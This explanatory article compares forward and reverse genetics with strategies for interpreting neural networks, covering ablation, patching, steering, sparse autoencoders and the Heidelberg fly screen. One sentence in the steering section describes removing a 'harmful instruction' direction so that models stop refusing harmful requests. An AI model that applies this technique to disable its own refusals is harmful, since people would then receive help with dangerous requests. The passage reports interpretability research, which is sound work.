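# Forward and reverse genetics as strategies for interpreting neural networks

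## Genes, network components and ways of disabling them

Forward and reverse genetics are two strategies for connecting an organism's genes with its traits. A researcher using forward genetics starts from a trait and searches for the genes responsible for it, while one using reverse genetics starts from a gene and asks what it does.

Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have much the same choice as geneticists. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on data rather than by a programmer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. A researcher can start from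 something the network does and look for the parts responsible, or pick a part and try to find out what it does.

In both genetics and interpretability, the basic experiment is to disable a part and see what changes. Interpretability researchers seldom describe this in genetic terms, so the parallels are analogies, some of them loose.

### Genes, mutations and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a protein or an RNA molecule. The order, or sequence, of DNA's four chemical bases encodes these instructions. A mutation is any change in that sequence, such as a change to a single base or the deletion of a whole piece of a chromosome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at a given place in the genome. Flies and people generally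 inherit two alleles of a gene, one from each parent. A phenotype is an observable trait, such as eye colour or hours of sleep.

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* normally has red eyes. In 1910 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan described a fly with white ones, and the gene responsible is still called *white*. The name confuses newcomers because it describes the fly in which the gene is broken, while a working copy gives red eyes. Rickle, Sudhakar and colleagues (2025) explain in *More than meets the eye* that the gene's protein is a transporter that moves the raw materials of eye pigment around inside the cell, and that without it the eye makes no pigment.

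A null allele has no function, while other loss-of-function alleles keep some. Born, Bieli and colleagues (2023), in *No apparent role for the Wari insulator in transcriptional regulation*, report that flies with partly working alleles of *white* have eye colours ranging from pale yellow to almost normal red. They also note that a female with one working copy and one null copy has essentially the same eye colour as a female with two working copies. Geneticists call such a null allele recessive because its effect shows only when no working copy is present.

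This spare capacity can hide the effect of a deletion. To test whether Wari, a short piece of DNA next to *white*, helps to keep the gene active, Born and colleagues deleted it. The eyes stayed red, but this was weak evidence because a modest drop in the gene's activity might not have shown. So they weakened the gene by deleting part of the DNA that boosts it in the eye, until eye colour varied with the number of gene copies, and then put Wari back. The colour still did not change noticeably, which is much better evidence that Wari does not matter there.

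Unlike loss-of-function mutations, those usually labelled gain-of-function either increase a gene's normal activity or give it a new one. Warnecke (2026), in *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?*, argues that the mutations under this label have so little in common that the term often misleads. It is safer to specify the kind of gain.

NHGRI's *Knockout* defines a knockout as the use of genetic engineering to inactivate or remove one or more specific genes. Scientists do this to learn about what those genes normally do. Morgan's fly was not a knockout in this sense, because nobody engineered its mutation.

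The effects a researcher finds from a knockout depend on what they measure and what they compare it with. Rickle and colleagues found that flies without working *white* also sleep less and move about more. To be confident of this, they first spent ten generations crossing a working copy of the gene into a white-eyed strain, so that the flies they compared were genetically very similar except at *white*. Many earlier studies had compared strains that differed in other genes too. Network researchers can get this control with little effort by running the same network on the same text twice, with one change.

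### Inside a transformer language model

Sharkey and colleagues ask which network should serve interpretability as *Drosophila melanogaster* serves genetics, and report that the field has not agreed on one. One common choice is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It is a transformer, the design that modern language models use. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how such models work.

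The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It does this using weights, which are numbers fixed by training that stay the same for every text. The numbers it computes from a particular text are called activations, and they vary with the text and the token position. The "activity" of a part of the model means its activations.

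The model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the token's current one.

- An attention block consists of several attention heads. A head assigns a degree of importance to the current position and each earlier one, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the result at the current position. Some heads put most of their weight on the immediately preceding token.
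- A feedforward block contains neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number that depends on how well the running total matches a pattern in the neuron's incoming weights. Each neuron also has an outgoing vector, and its activation determines how much of that vector the block adds.

After the last layer, the model converts the final running total into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little on its own and researchers usually compare two. If one token's logit is *d* points above another's, the model assigns the first token *e*<sup>*d*</sup> times the probability of the second, where *e* is about 2.72.

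A component here is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and alter, from one weight to a whole layer.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Most neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. Attention heads have the same problem. A few neurons do represent one recognisable thing, as some early researchers hoped every neuron would.

The reason is easiest to see in a layer with only two neurons. Each state of the layer is a point on a graph, with one neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The model might represent a property of the text, such as being in French, by moving the point in a certain direction, which need not lie along an axis. If "French" points mostly upwards and slightly to the right, while "about cooking" points mostly to the right and slightly upwards, both neurons become more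 active for both properties. Someone who looked at either neuron alone would see it respond to French text and to recipes, and would struggle to say what it was for. The arithmetic inside a feedforward block encourages properties to line up with single neurons, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, but does not guarantee it.

A language model probably has to represent far more properties than it has neurons in a layer, so the properties cannot each have their own neuron. Superposition is the representation of these properties as overlapping directions across the same neurons. It works as long as each property is rare, because properties that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments on toy models in which superposition appeared when the experimenters made the properties rare. For large models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues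 think it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or just useful.

If directions are better units than neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. This list is called the dictionary, and it can have many more entries than the layer has neurons. Each entry, called a dictionary feature, is a direction that is active on few inputs and ideally corresponds to one recognisable property.

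Dictionary features are less well defined than genes, whose positions on a chromosome do not depend on the method used to find them. The activity rebuilt from the features never exactly matches the original, and the features found depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on text from the model's general training data mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had one.

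### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation is the neural network counterpart of a gene knockout. The researcher replaces a component's activity or weights with a neutral value and measures how the output changes. Several values could count as neutral, and the choice can affect the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activity with zeros, so an ablated attention head adds nothing to the running total. This is simple, but later layers may never have received a total without that head's contribution, and they may go wrong for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activity over a set of reference texts, which preserves whatever the component does on all of them and removes what is specific to the current text. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activity on another text drawn at random from the reference set,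 so the substitute is at least an activity the network really produces. Ferrando and colleagues remark that "ablation" is a slightly odd word for replacing activity rather than removing it, but the usage is common.

Activation patching means copying a component's activity from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Resample ablation does this with a random source text, but in most patching experiments the researcher chooses the source for a purpose. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying the output of a feedforward block from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the model's answer from Italy to France. A researcher can also patch activity from a run that gives the right answer into one that gives the wrong answer, to see whether this restores the right answer. Born and colleagues did something similar when they put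 Wari back into flies that lacked it.

Patching can only detect differences between the two texts. Sharkey and colleagues consider prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy. Swapping activity between them can locate the components that separate Paris from Rome, but not the components that make the answer a city, because their activity is the same in both runs. A component can therefore look unimportant because both answers depend on it.

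A small example with invented numbers shows how researchers measure an effect. Suppose that on the prompt "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a logit of 12 and "Rome" a logit of 9. The correct answer is 3 points ahead, which makes it about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. The researcher ablates one attention head and runs the same prompt again. Now "Paris" has 10.5 and "Rome" has 9.5, so the lead is 1 point and "Paris" is only about 2.7 times as probable. The head's measured effect is the drop in the lead:

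3 − 1 = 2 points.

The model still prefers "Paris" to "Rome", so a researcher who checked only which of the two ranked higher would have concluded that the head does nothing. Similarly, eye colour alone does not distinguish a female fly with one working copy of *white* from a female with two.

The figure of 2 applies to one prompt, one wrong answer and one kind of ablation, so researchers normally average over many prompts. It also includes indirect effects, because the model recomputes everything downstream of the ablated head. It does not mean that the head supplies two thirds of the answer, because ablating another head might also reduce the lead by 2 points, and the two effects would then add up to more than the whole lead.

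Steering adds to the activity instead of replacing it. The researcher multiplies a direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the running total as the model produces text. Ferrando and colleagues report that subtracting a direction for positive sentiment is enough to make a model write negative text. A researcher can also ablate a direction by subtracting only the part of the activity that lies along it. In one case that Ferrando and colleagues describe, researchers found a direction that separated harmful instructions from harmless ones and removed it from every component's output, which stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Adding a direction is a little like a gain-of-function mutation of the "more of the same" kind, though at high strengths it may push the activity well outside its normal range, which is also a concern with zero ablation.

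### Altering weights and altering activations

A change to the weights affects the network on every input, because the network uses the same weights at every token position of every text. A change to the activations affects only one run, and the researcher can confine it to one text or even one token position. In the example above, the researcher could have ablated the head only at the word "France".

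The two kinds of change sometimes have the same effect. For example, setting all of a head's output weights to zero has the same result as zero-ablating that head at every position of every text. An ordinary gene knockout resembles this permanent change, since the gene is missing from every cell throughout the animal's life. Conditional knockouts, which take effect only in a chosen tissue or at a chosen time, are closer to ablating activations. However, a fly with an ordinary knockout has developed without the gene, and its body may have adjusted to the loss. A network ablated after training has had no chance to relearn, although its later layers may still react to the change within the same run.

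## What makes an investigation forward or reverse

Forward and reverse strategies differ in what the researcher fixes before the experiment. Ablating a component and measuring the change gives the same number under either strategy. *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes forward genetics as centred on the phenotype and reverse genetics as centred on the gene. The same definition applies to neural networks, with "component" in place of "gene" and "behaviour" in place of "phenotype".

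### A table of effects

Write E(i, j) for the effect of altering component i on behaviour j:

E(i, j) = (score on behaviour j with the network intact) − (score on behaviour j with component i altered)

A positive number means that the component helps with the behaviour. These numbers fill a table with one row for each component and one column for each behaviour. In a forward study the researcher fixes a behaviour j and reads down its column, and in a reverse study the researcher fixes a component i and reads along its row. The table was devised for this reference, and the researchers cited here do not define their strategies with it.

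In this small example with invented numbers, the components are four attention heads. Each number is how many logit points the correct answer's lead drops when the researcher ablates that head.

| Ablated head | Naming capitals | Closing brackets | Matching verb to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 |

A forward researcher who wants to know how the model names capitals makes four measurements and finds heads A and C. The two look much alike in the capitals column. Only their rows show that A affects capitals and little else, while the model needs C for everything on the list. Replogle and colleagues describe this problem in genetic screens, where a simple phenotype such as growth can group together genes that act through different mechanisms, and separating them takes a lot of further work.

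A reverse researcher who picks head D runs three tests on it. D helps the model close brackets but slightly harms verb agreement, which improves when D is removed. Someone studying capitals would have discarded D. If the reverse researcher had picked B instead, all three results would have been close to zero, and the researcher couldn't have told whether B is useless or does something the tests don't cover.

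B's row shows an asymmetry between the strategies. Once a forward researcher has settled on a list of components, they can complete a column by ablating every component on it, and so finish the search for single heads that affect capitals. A reverse researcher can never fully show that a head does nothing, because that would mean completing a row, and nobody can list everything that a language model does.

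The starting choice also limits what a study can find unexpectedly. Sánchez-Arcila and Jensen (2022), in *Forward Genetics in Apicomplexa Biology*, a review of genetic work on resistance to a group of parasites, call forward genetics unbiased because it needs no hypothesis about how genes produce the trait. Replogle and colleagues object that the researcher still has to choose the trait first, which limits accidental discovery. A forward study can therefore turn up unexpected genes, but only for the chosen trait. In reverse genetics, the bias comes from the choice of gene, which, according to Sánchez-Arcila and Jensen, rests on some prior understanding or prediction of what the gene does.

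Each entry in the table depends on the kind of alteration, so zero ablation and mean ablation would give different tables. An entry shows the size of an effect but not how the component produces it. Each row records the effect of altering one component alone, so two heads that can each do the same job may both score close to zero.

### Cases that are hard to classify

CRISPR is a technique in which a protein called Cas9 cuts DNA at a place determined by a short guide RNA. The researcher designs each guide for a known gene, so Sánchez-Arcila and Jensen put CRISPR in the reverse-genetics toolkit, but they count large CRISPR screens as forward genetics.

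*Genome-scale CRISPR-Cas9 knockout screening in human cells* describes an early screen that was forward even though every knockout in it was targeted. Shalem, Sanjana and colleagues used 64,751 guides to target 18,080 human genes. One of their experiments, summarised in *Application of CRISPR genetic screens to investigate neurological diseases*, used vemurafenib, a drug that kills cancer cells carrying a particular mutation. The team used a virus to deliver the guides to cells with that mutation, treated the cells with the drug and then sequenced the guides in the survivors. If a guide had become more common, losing its target gene had probably protected the cell. The screen was forward because the researchers chose the trait, survival under the drug, before they began and did not know which genes would affect it.

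An investigation called a "screen" can also be either forward or reverse. In this reference, the word means a test of many altered components for one chosen effect, but geneticists also use it more widely. Gapp, Konopka and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel reverse genetic screening in mutant human cells using transcriptomics*, started with 64 human cell lines, each lacking a known gene. They exposed every line to ten stimuli, such as a substance that mimics lack of oxygen, and measured how the activity of thousands of genes changed. Their screen was reverse because they chose which missing genes to study in advance, then looked for whatever effects appeared.

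Replogle and colleagues went further and filled in a whole table. They turned down 9,866 genes, usually one per cell, and recorded the RNA in each cell as a broad readout of what had changed. They describe this as combining the two strategies, because the same data can show which genes cause a given change and what changes when a given gene is turned down. In *Building, benchmarking, and exploring perturbative maps of transcriptional and morphological data*, Celik, Hütter and colleagues (2024) call genome-scale experiments with rich readouts "reverse-genetics". With a full table, it seems better to apply the label "forward" or "reverse" to the question someone asks of the data than to the experiment that produced them.

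In a genome-wide association study, researchers don't alter anything. They read many people's DNA at positions across the genome where people commonly differ, and look for variants that go together with a trait. Sánchez-Arcila and Jensen class this as forward genetics, which fits the order of the work, since the trait comes first. But the study finds associations, whereas the table lists effects. A variant may go with a disease only because it lies near another variant that contributes to the disease, as neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together. "Forward" therefore describes the order of an investigation, not the strength of its causal evidence. A network researcher who recorded which neurons were active whenever a model made a certain mistake would also be working forward, and would also find only associations.

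A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a layer's activity. The researcher fixes the property, and training then finds the neurons or directions that predict it, which is the forward order again. However, being in French is a property of the input, not something the model does. A successful probe shows that the layer's activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. Probing is therefore more like an association study than a CRISPR screen. To get an entry in the table, the researcher would have to ablate the direction the probe found and measure a behaviour, such as whether the model still answers French questions in French.

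Steering vectors, the directions used in steering, can change category partway through a project. A common way to build one is to write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the model's activity over each set and subtract one average from the other. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for controlling which language a model uses. The researchers give the model pairs of prompts that are identical except for a cue towards either English or a target language, so that differences of topic or format do not get mixed up with the difference of language. They then alter dictionary features and translate the alteration back into the layer's ordinary activity:

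new activity = old activity + Dec(Δz)

Here Δz is the change to the features, and Dec is the part of the sparse autoencoder that turns features back into activity.

Finding the direction is forward work, because the researcher chose the behaviour first. If the researcher steers with it and checks only that behaviour, the result is a single entry in the table. If the researcher then keeps the direction fixed and tests arithmetic, politeness and length of answer, that is reverse work on a component found by a forward search. Unlike a hit in a CRISPR screen, a direction built by subtracting averages was not on any list beforehand, so the researcher has added a new row to the table.

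### Two published distinctions

Interpretability researchers have drawn similar distinctions that only partly match the genetic one. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish "reverse engineering" from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, the researcher divides the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher proposes a concept that the network might use and looks for the components that correspond to it, for example by training a probe.

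*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "where-then-what" from "what-then-where". The "where" is a place in the network, and the "what" is an algorithm simple enough for a person to understand.

| Approach | The researcher starts with | The researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Forward genetics | a trait | the genes behind it |
| Reverse genetics | a gene | the traits it affects |
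| Roles for components | a component | its role |
| Components for roles | a concept or role | the components that fit it |
| Where-then-what | a behaviour | a circuit, and then its algorithm |
| What-then-where | a behaviour and a hypothesised algorithm | the place where the network carries it out |

Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between finding roles for components, which follows the order of reverse genetics, and finding components for roles, which follows the order of forward genetics. However, the search for components can start from a concept that the network merely represents, while a forward geneticist starts from something observable.

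The distinction that Méloux and colleagues draw lies elsewhere, because the behaviour comes first in both of their strategies. In where-then-what, the researcher looks for a circuit, which is a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour. One measure of success is the circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same answer)

A circuit that agrees with the network on 96 inputs out of 100 has an error of 0.04. Once the circuit is good enough, the researcher tries to interpret its parts, for example by finding the inputs that activate each part most strongly. Interpreting one part at a time resembles reverse genetics, but the researcher selected those parts by starting from a behaviour. Where-then-what is therefore a forward strategy with some component-first work at the end. Geneticists do the same when they find an unfamiliar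 gene in a screen and then study what it does.

What-then-where is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a small network receives two yes-or-no inputs and answers yes when exactly one of them is yes. A researcher might guess that it works out two intermediate facts, "at least one is yes" and "both are yes", and answers yes when the first is true and the second false. The researcher picks a group of neurons that might hold "both are yes" and tests the guess as follows:

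1. Run the network on (yes, no). The correct answer is yes.
2. Run it on (yes, yes), and copy the activity of the chosen neurons from this run into the first one.
3. Do the same swap in the algorithm. "At least one is yes" is still true, but "both are yes" has become true as well, so the algorithm's answer changes to no.
4. Check whether the network's answer has also changed to no.

Step 2 is activation patching. The researcher repeats the test with other pairs of inputs and measures how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the swap. A score of 1 means they always agree. A high score is evidence that the network does something equivalent to the algorithm at that place, although Méloux and colleagues found in small networks that several incompatible explanations could all get perfect scores.

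Although where-then-what is largely forward, what-then-where is not reverse. A what-then-where researcher has a proposed function and does not know where to find it, which is almost the opposite of a reverse geneticist, who has a gene and does not know its function. In the table of effects, the what-then-where researcher has fixed the column and added a guess about how the rows work together.

The investigation then depends on a good guess about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues report that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that earlier researchers proposed a few by hand. A researcher who picks a single component and ablates it avoids this problem but learns much less from one success.

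### Two meanings of "reverse"

A reverse engineer starts with a finished machine and tries to recover its design, while an engineer goes from the design to the machine. Reverse genetics goes from gene to trait, the opposite of the order in which geneticists traditionally worked. Forward geneticists could reasonably describe their work as reverse engineering an organism, even though they do not practise reverse genetics.

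The confusion is easy to make because Sharkey and colleagues use "reverse engineering" for component-first work, which follows the same order as reverse genetics. But Méloux and colleagues apply the phrase to both of their strategies, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses it for starting from an algorithm, which is close to what-then-where. Its example comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. An algorithmic account of such learning relies on the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, and neuroscientists found populations of neurons that encode this difference.

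Even within genetics, "reverse" has had more than one meaning. Holland's *Reverse Genetics Methods*, a magazine article from around the time researchers identified the cystic fibrosis gene, used the term for the search for genes behind known diseases, which most geneticists would now call forward genetics. *Pediatric Sarcomas*, a review of research on childhood cancers, describes screening as "the reverse of the classical approach", where the classical approach is to make a known change to a cell and watch what happens. A biologist interviewed by Web of Stories rejects the name "reverse genetics" and prefers "inside-out", arguing that biology has always gone from the phenotype inwards. The terms "behaviour-first" and "component-first" avoid this problem because neither depends on which order came first historically.

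### Who has used genetic terms for networks

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) borrow from genetics most thoroughly, in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*. They alter the weights of language models and call each alteration a mutation. They call any changed output a phenotype, and if the output stays the same they call the mutation silent. Their "phenotype" is broader than a behaviour chosen in advance, because a single changed word is enough.

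Other papers borrow less from genetics. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes a search for "phenotype-linked units" in two language models, but its phenotypes are types of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. The researchers use data from people with aphasia to rank the units, disable more and more of the top-ranked ones and score the damaged model on a clinical test. They take their vocabulary from neurology, but they work in the forward order. *Neural FOXP2* borrows mainly in its title, which refers to a human gene that affects speech.

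More generally, the philosophy paper *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges AI researchers to adopt coordinated discovery strategies from the life sciences. Its argument supports looking to biologists for methods, but it does not show that any particular genetic method will work on a neural network.

### How genomes and networks differ

Geneticists mostly work from an established list of genes. Researchers argue about where some genes begin and end, and DNA outside genes can matter too, which is why Born and colleagues tested Wari. Still, two laboratories studying *white* are studying the same gene. Researchers who study neural networks have to choose their own units. Sharkey and colleagues make this choice the first step of reverse engineering, and warn that networks do not naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons and layers.

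The choice of unit can vary a great deal, even within one project. In the aphasia study, a unit in one model was a single dimension inside a feedforward block. The other model has several feedforward blocks in each layer and sends each token to only some of them, and there a unit was a whole block. Hu and colleagues altered square blocks of 64 by 64 weights, so each "mutation" changed 4,096 weights.

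The choice of unit matters for both strategies, because an experiment may find no effect only because it tested the wrong units. If a thousand neurons each contribute a little to a task, a forward researcher who ablates them one by one may find nothing, while one who ablates the right direction in activation space may find a large effect. A reverse researcher also risks spending months on a neuron that was never a sensible unit to study.

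Neural networks can be altered more precisely than cells. Genetic tools often miss their target or hit it only partly. In the experiment by Replogle and colleagues, the typical gene lost 85.5% of its activity in one type of cell and 91.6% in another, and about 7.5% of the alterations also turned down a neighbouring gene. Cells also vary, so the team collected more than 2.5 million of them, with a median of over 100 for each alteration. Gapp and colleagues found that around 15% of their knockout cells behaved as if they were short of oxygen. Because other cells with the same gene knocked out did not consistently behave this way, the team concluded that the missing gene was probably not the cause.

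A researcher can set one neuron in a network to exactly zero, leave every weight unchanged and repeat the run as often as needed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) lists among its reasons for optimism about interpretability that researchers can run any counterfactual experiment quickly and cheaply, and observe everything to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. They can in principle test every component of a network, whereas geneticists find that some genes are hard to knock out and that some knockouts kill the cell.

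Testing every component takes time, however, and Hu and colleagues altered weights in blocks to save computation. To repeat an experiment exactly, the researcher must also control randomness, since language models usually pick each word partly at random. Hu and colleagues got different maps from the same coding task when they changed the random seed, the number that determines those picks. More importantly, an exact alteration does not guarantee a clear interpretation, and the result of a zero ablation is ambiguous however precisely the researcher measures it.

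A network researcher can confine an intervention to one input and then run that same input again without it. Genetics has no close counterpart to this. Even with a conditional knockout, a geneticist cannot return the same fly to the same moment and run it again with the gene intact. In *Neural FOXP2*, the alteration can differ for every prompt and at every step of the answer. A column of the table can therefore be as narrow as one word in one prompt. Such narrow interventions allow very clean comparisons, but the results are somewhat less general. A head that matters for "The capital of France is" may not matter when the same question is part of a quiz.

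Classical forward genetics depends on inheritance. Sánchez-Arcila and Jensen describe how researchers cross animals that differ in a trait and track which stretches of chromosome the affected offspring received. This works because parents and offspring have the same genes in the same order. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that conventional artificial networks have no true inheritance and no developmental constraints like those of living things, so biological methods that depend on these features would need substantial reworking. If two networks are trained from different random starting points, the 500th neuron of a layer in one may have nothing to do with the 500th neuron of that layer in the other. Network researchers therefore cannot easily search a population for natural variants, and usually have to make variants by altering one trained network.

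## How the two strategies work in genetics and what each has found

Geneticists often make their own variants too. In a typical forward screen they damage genes at random, breed from the treated animals and look for descendants in which the chosen trait has changed. In the best-known example, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, working in Heidelberg in 1979 and 1980, searched for the genes that lay out the body of the fruit fly embryo.

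They started from the trait partly because they had no practical way to start from the genes. In his Nobel lecture, Wieschaus (1995) recalls that molecular cloning was still new and that biologists had no obvious tools for studying single genes in complex organisms. Estimates of the number of different RNA molecules in an embryo ranged from 10,000 to 50,000, and nobody knew which ones mattered for the body pattern.

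### A forward screen, step by step

Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard (2016) describe their own procedure in *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila*. They chose to examine the pattern of the larva's cuticle, its outer skin, where belts of tiny teeth mark the body segments. The cuticle stays intact for some time after an embryo dies, so they could study mutants that never hatched.

They began by feeding male flies EMS, a chemical that mostly changes single bases of DNA. At their dose, about one treated sperm in 1,000 carried a mutation in any given gene.

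The breeding that followed was most of the work. Many mutations are recessive, so a fly with only one mutant copy of a gene looks normal. Each treated sperm carried its own set of mutations, so the team founded a separate family from each one. After two generations of inbreeding, some brothers and sisters in a family carried the same mutated chromosome. When these mated, a quarter of their eggs inherited the mutation from both parents. The team followed one chromosome at a time, and avoided much of the sorting by breeding in other mutations that killed unwanted offspring at high temperature.

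Next they inspected the eggs that had not hatched. Two people always looked together through a shared microscope, because one tired observer might miss something. They discarded families whose dead embryos looked normal or just underdeveloped, and kept any family in which about a quarter of the embryos had the same specific defect. They did not know what to expect, so they did not limit themselves to one feature of the cuticle. This way they could find unexpected defects more easily than if they had searched only for missing segments, for example.

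The team now had hundreds of mutants but did not know how many genes were involved, since two families might carry different mutations in the same gene. In a complementation test, a researcher checks for this by crossing a carrier from one family with a carrier from the other. A quarter of the embryos inherit two mutated chromosomes, one from each parent. If both mutations damage the same gene, these embryos have no working copy of it and look mutant. If the mutations damage different genes, the embryos still have one working copy of each and develop normally. Geneticists then say that the two mutations complement each other. Mutations that fail to complement each other form a complementation group, which the team counted as one gene.

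Testing every pair among 600 mutants would take nearly 180,000 crosses. The team therefore sorted the mutants by appearance and tested those that looked alike. This worked less well when one mutation left a gene partly working and another destroyed it, because the embryos could look quite different.

The last step was to map each gene, or find its position on a chromosome. When a female fly makes eggs, her paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA, and genes that lie close to each other are usually inherited together. The team could estimate a gene's position from how often offspring inherited its mutation along with a second mutation that had a visible effect and a known position. They also crossed mutants with flies that lacked a known stretch of chromosome. If offspring that inherited both the mutation and the deletion showed the mutant defect, the gene had to lie within the missing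 stretch. The team had such deletions for about 40% of the genome.

At this point they knew roughly where each gene was and what happened without it, but not what protein it encoded. They and others identified the proteins later, gene by gene.

Mapping can be tedious, but skipping it is risky even when there is already a likely candidate gene. *Identification of a new allele of O-fucosyltransferase 1* (Shi, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. The team screened flies carrying transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into chromosomes and so mark the genes they break. In one line, some stem cells in the gut multiplied too fast, and the marked gene was *stumble*. But *stumble* was not active in the gut, flies without it had normal guts, and supplying it did not correct the defect. Mapping led the team to a second, unmarked break in another gene, *O-fut1*. Restoring *O-fut1*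 corrected the defect completely. Geneticists call this test a rescue, and a successful one is good evidence that they have the right gene.

### How many genes a screen misses

The fly team published the full results in 1984 in three papers, all titled *Mutations affecting the pattern of the larval cuticle in Drosophila melanogaster*. Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus and Kluding established 5,764 families for the second chromosome. Of these, 4,217 carried at least one new lethal mutation, and 2,843 had enough unhatched eggs to be worth inspecting. Jürgens, Wieschaus and colleagues derived 12,600 families for the third chromosome. Wieschaus, Nüsslein-Volhard and Jürgens examined embryos from 2,711 families with lethal mutations on the X chromosome. Only 21% of those mutations killed the fly as an embryo, and only 3% also caused visible defects.

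In total, Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard count 26,978 families and about 17,200 lethal mutations. The team kept almost 600 mutants and assigned them to 120 genes.

To judge how complete such a list is, suppose that each family has a small chance *p* of carrying a mutation in a particular gene. The chance that all *N* families miss the gene is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is small, this is very close to

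fraction of genes missed = *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *m* = *N* × *p*

and *m* is the average number of mutations per gene. At one mutation per 1,000 families, 3,000 families give an average of 3, and the fraction missed is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%.

| Average mutations per gene | Genes missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

A screen approaches saturation as the share of missed genes approaches zero. The early families reveal many new genes, but the later ones mostly reveal more mutations in genes already found. Going from an average of 3 mutations per gene to an average of 5 takes two thirds more work and finds about another 4% of the genes.

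The same formula gives the number of lethal mutations, which nobody could count directly because one family might carry several. On the second chromosome, 1,547 of the 5,764 families (26.8%) had no new lethal mutation. That corresponds to an average of 1.32 lethal mutations per family, or about 7,600 in total, which is the number Nüsslein-Volhard and colleagues report.

The team worked from an estimate that about 5,000 fly genes are essential, meaning that the fly dies without them. The 17,200 lethal mutations in the whole screen therefore averaged 3.4 per essential gene, so the screen should have missed about 3% of those genes. At that rate, only about four genes that affect the cuticle pattern would be missing from a list of 120. The estimate of 5,000 was rough because it came from counting visible bands on the fly's giant chromosomes, which later turned out to match genes imperfectly.

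A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every gene is equally easy to hit. A long gene is a larger target than a short one, and some proteins tolerate changes that would ruin others. Nairz, Zipperlen and colleagues (2004), in *A reverse genetic screen in Drosophila using a deletion-inducing mutagen*, estimate that only about 22% of EMS mutations damage the protein. They use plant data in which 5% of mutations cut the protein short and 51% swapped one amino acid for another, and assume that about a third of the swaps damage the protein.

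For the same average number of mutations per gene, a screen always misses more genes when some are easier to mutate than others. Suppose that half the genes receive an average of one mutation and the other half an average of five. The overall average is still 3, but the screen misses 37% of the hard genes and 0.7% of the easy ones, which is nearly 19% of all genes instead of 5%. The extra mutations in the easy genes are mostly wasted, because one mutation is enough to find a gene.

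The fly results show signs of this. The team found an average of four or five mutants per gene. If all 120 genes had been equally easy to hit, between 4 and 10 of them should have turned up only once, but 20 did. The screen therefore probably missed more genes than the simple formula suggests, although not necessarily many more.

The team also judged saturation by watching for repeats. Towards the end of each screen, new mutations kept falling in genes the team had already found. A later screen of the X chromosome, as large as the original, added only one gene, *brinker*.

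However, a screen repeated with the same chemical and the same trait misses the same genes. Geneticists who removed large regions of chromosome instead of changing single bases found another 8 to 10 places in the genome that affect the embryo's early development. Corey Goodman's laboratory screened 13,000 lines with markers for internal tissue and found several more genes that shape the nervous system. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard note that both yields were low compared with their own. Even so, a screen can be saturated only for the genes that its mutagen can damage and whose loss changes the chosen trait.

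### What forward geneticists have found

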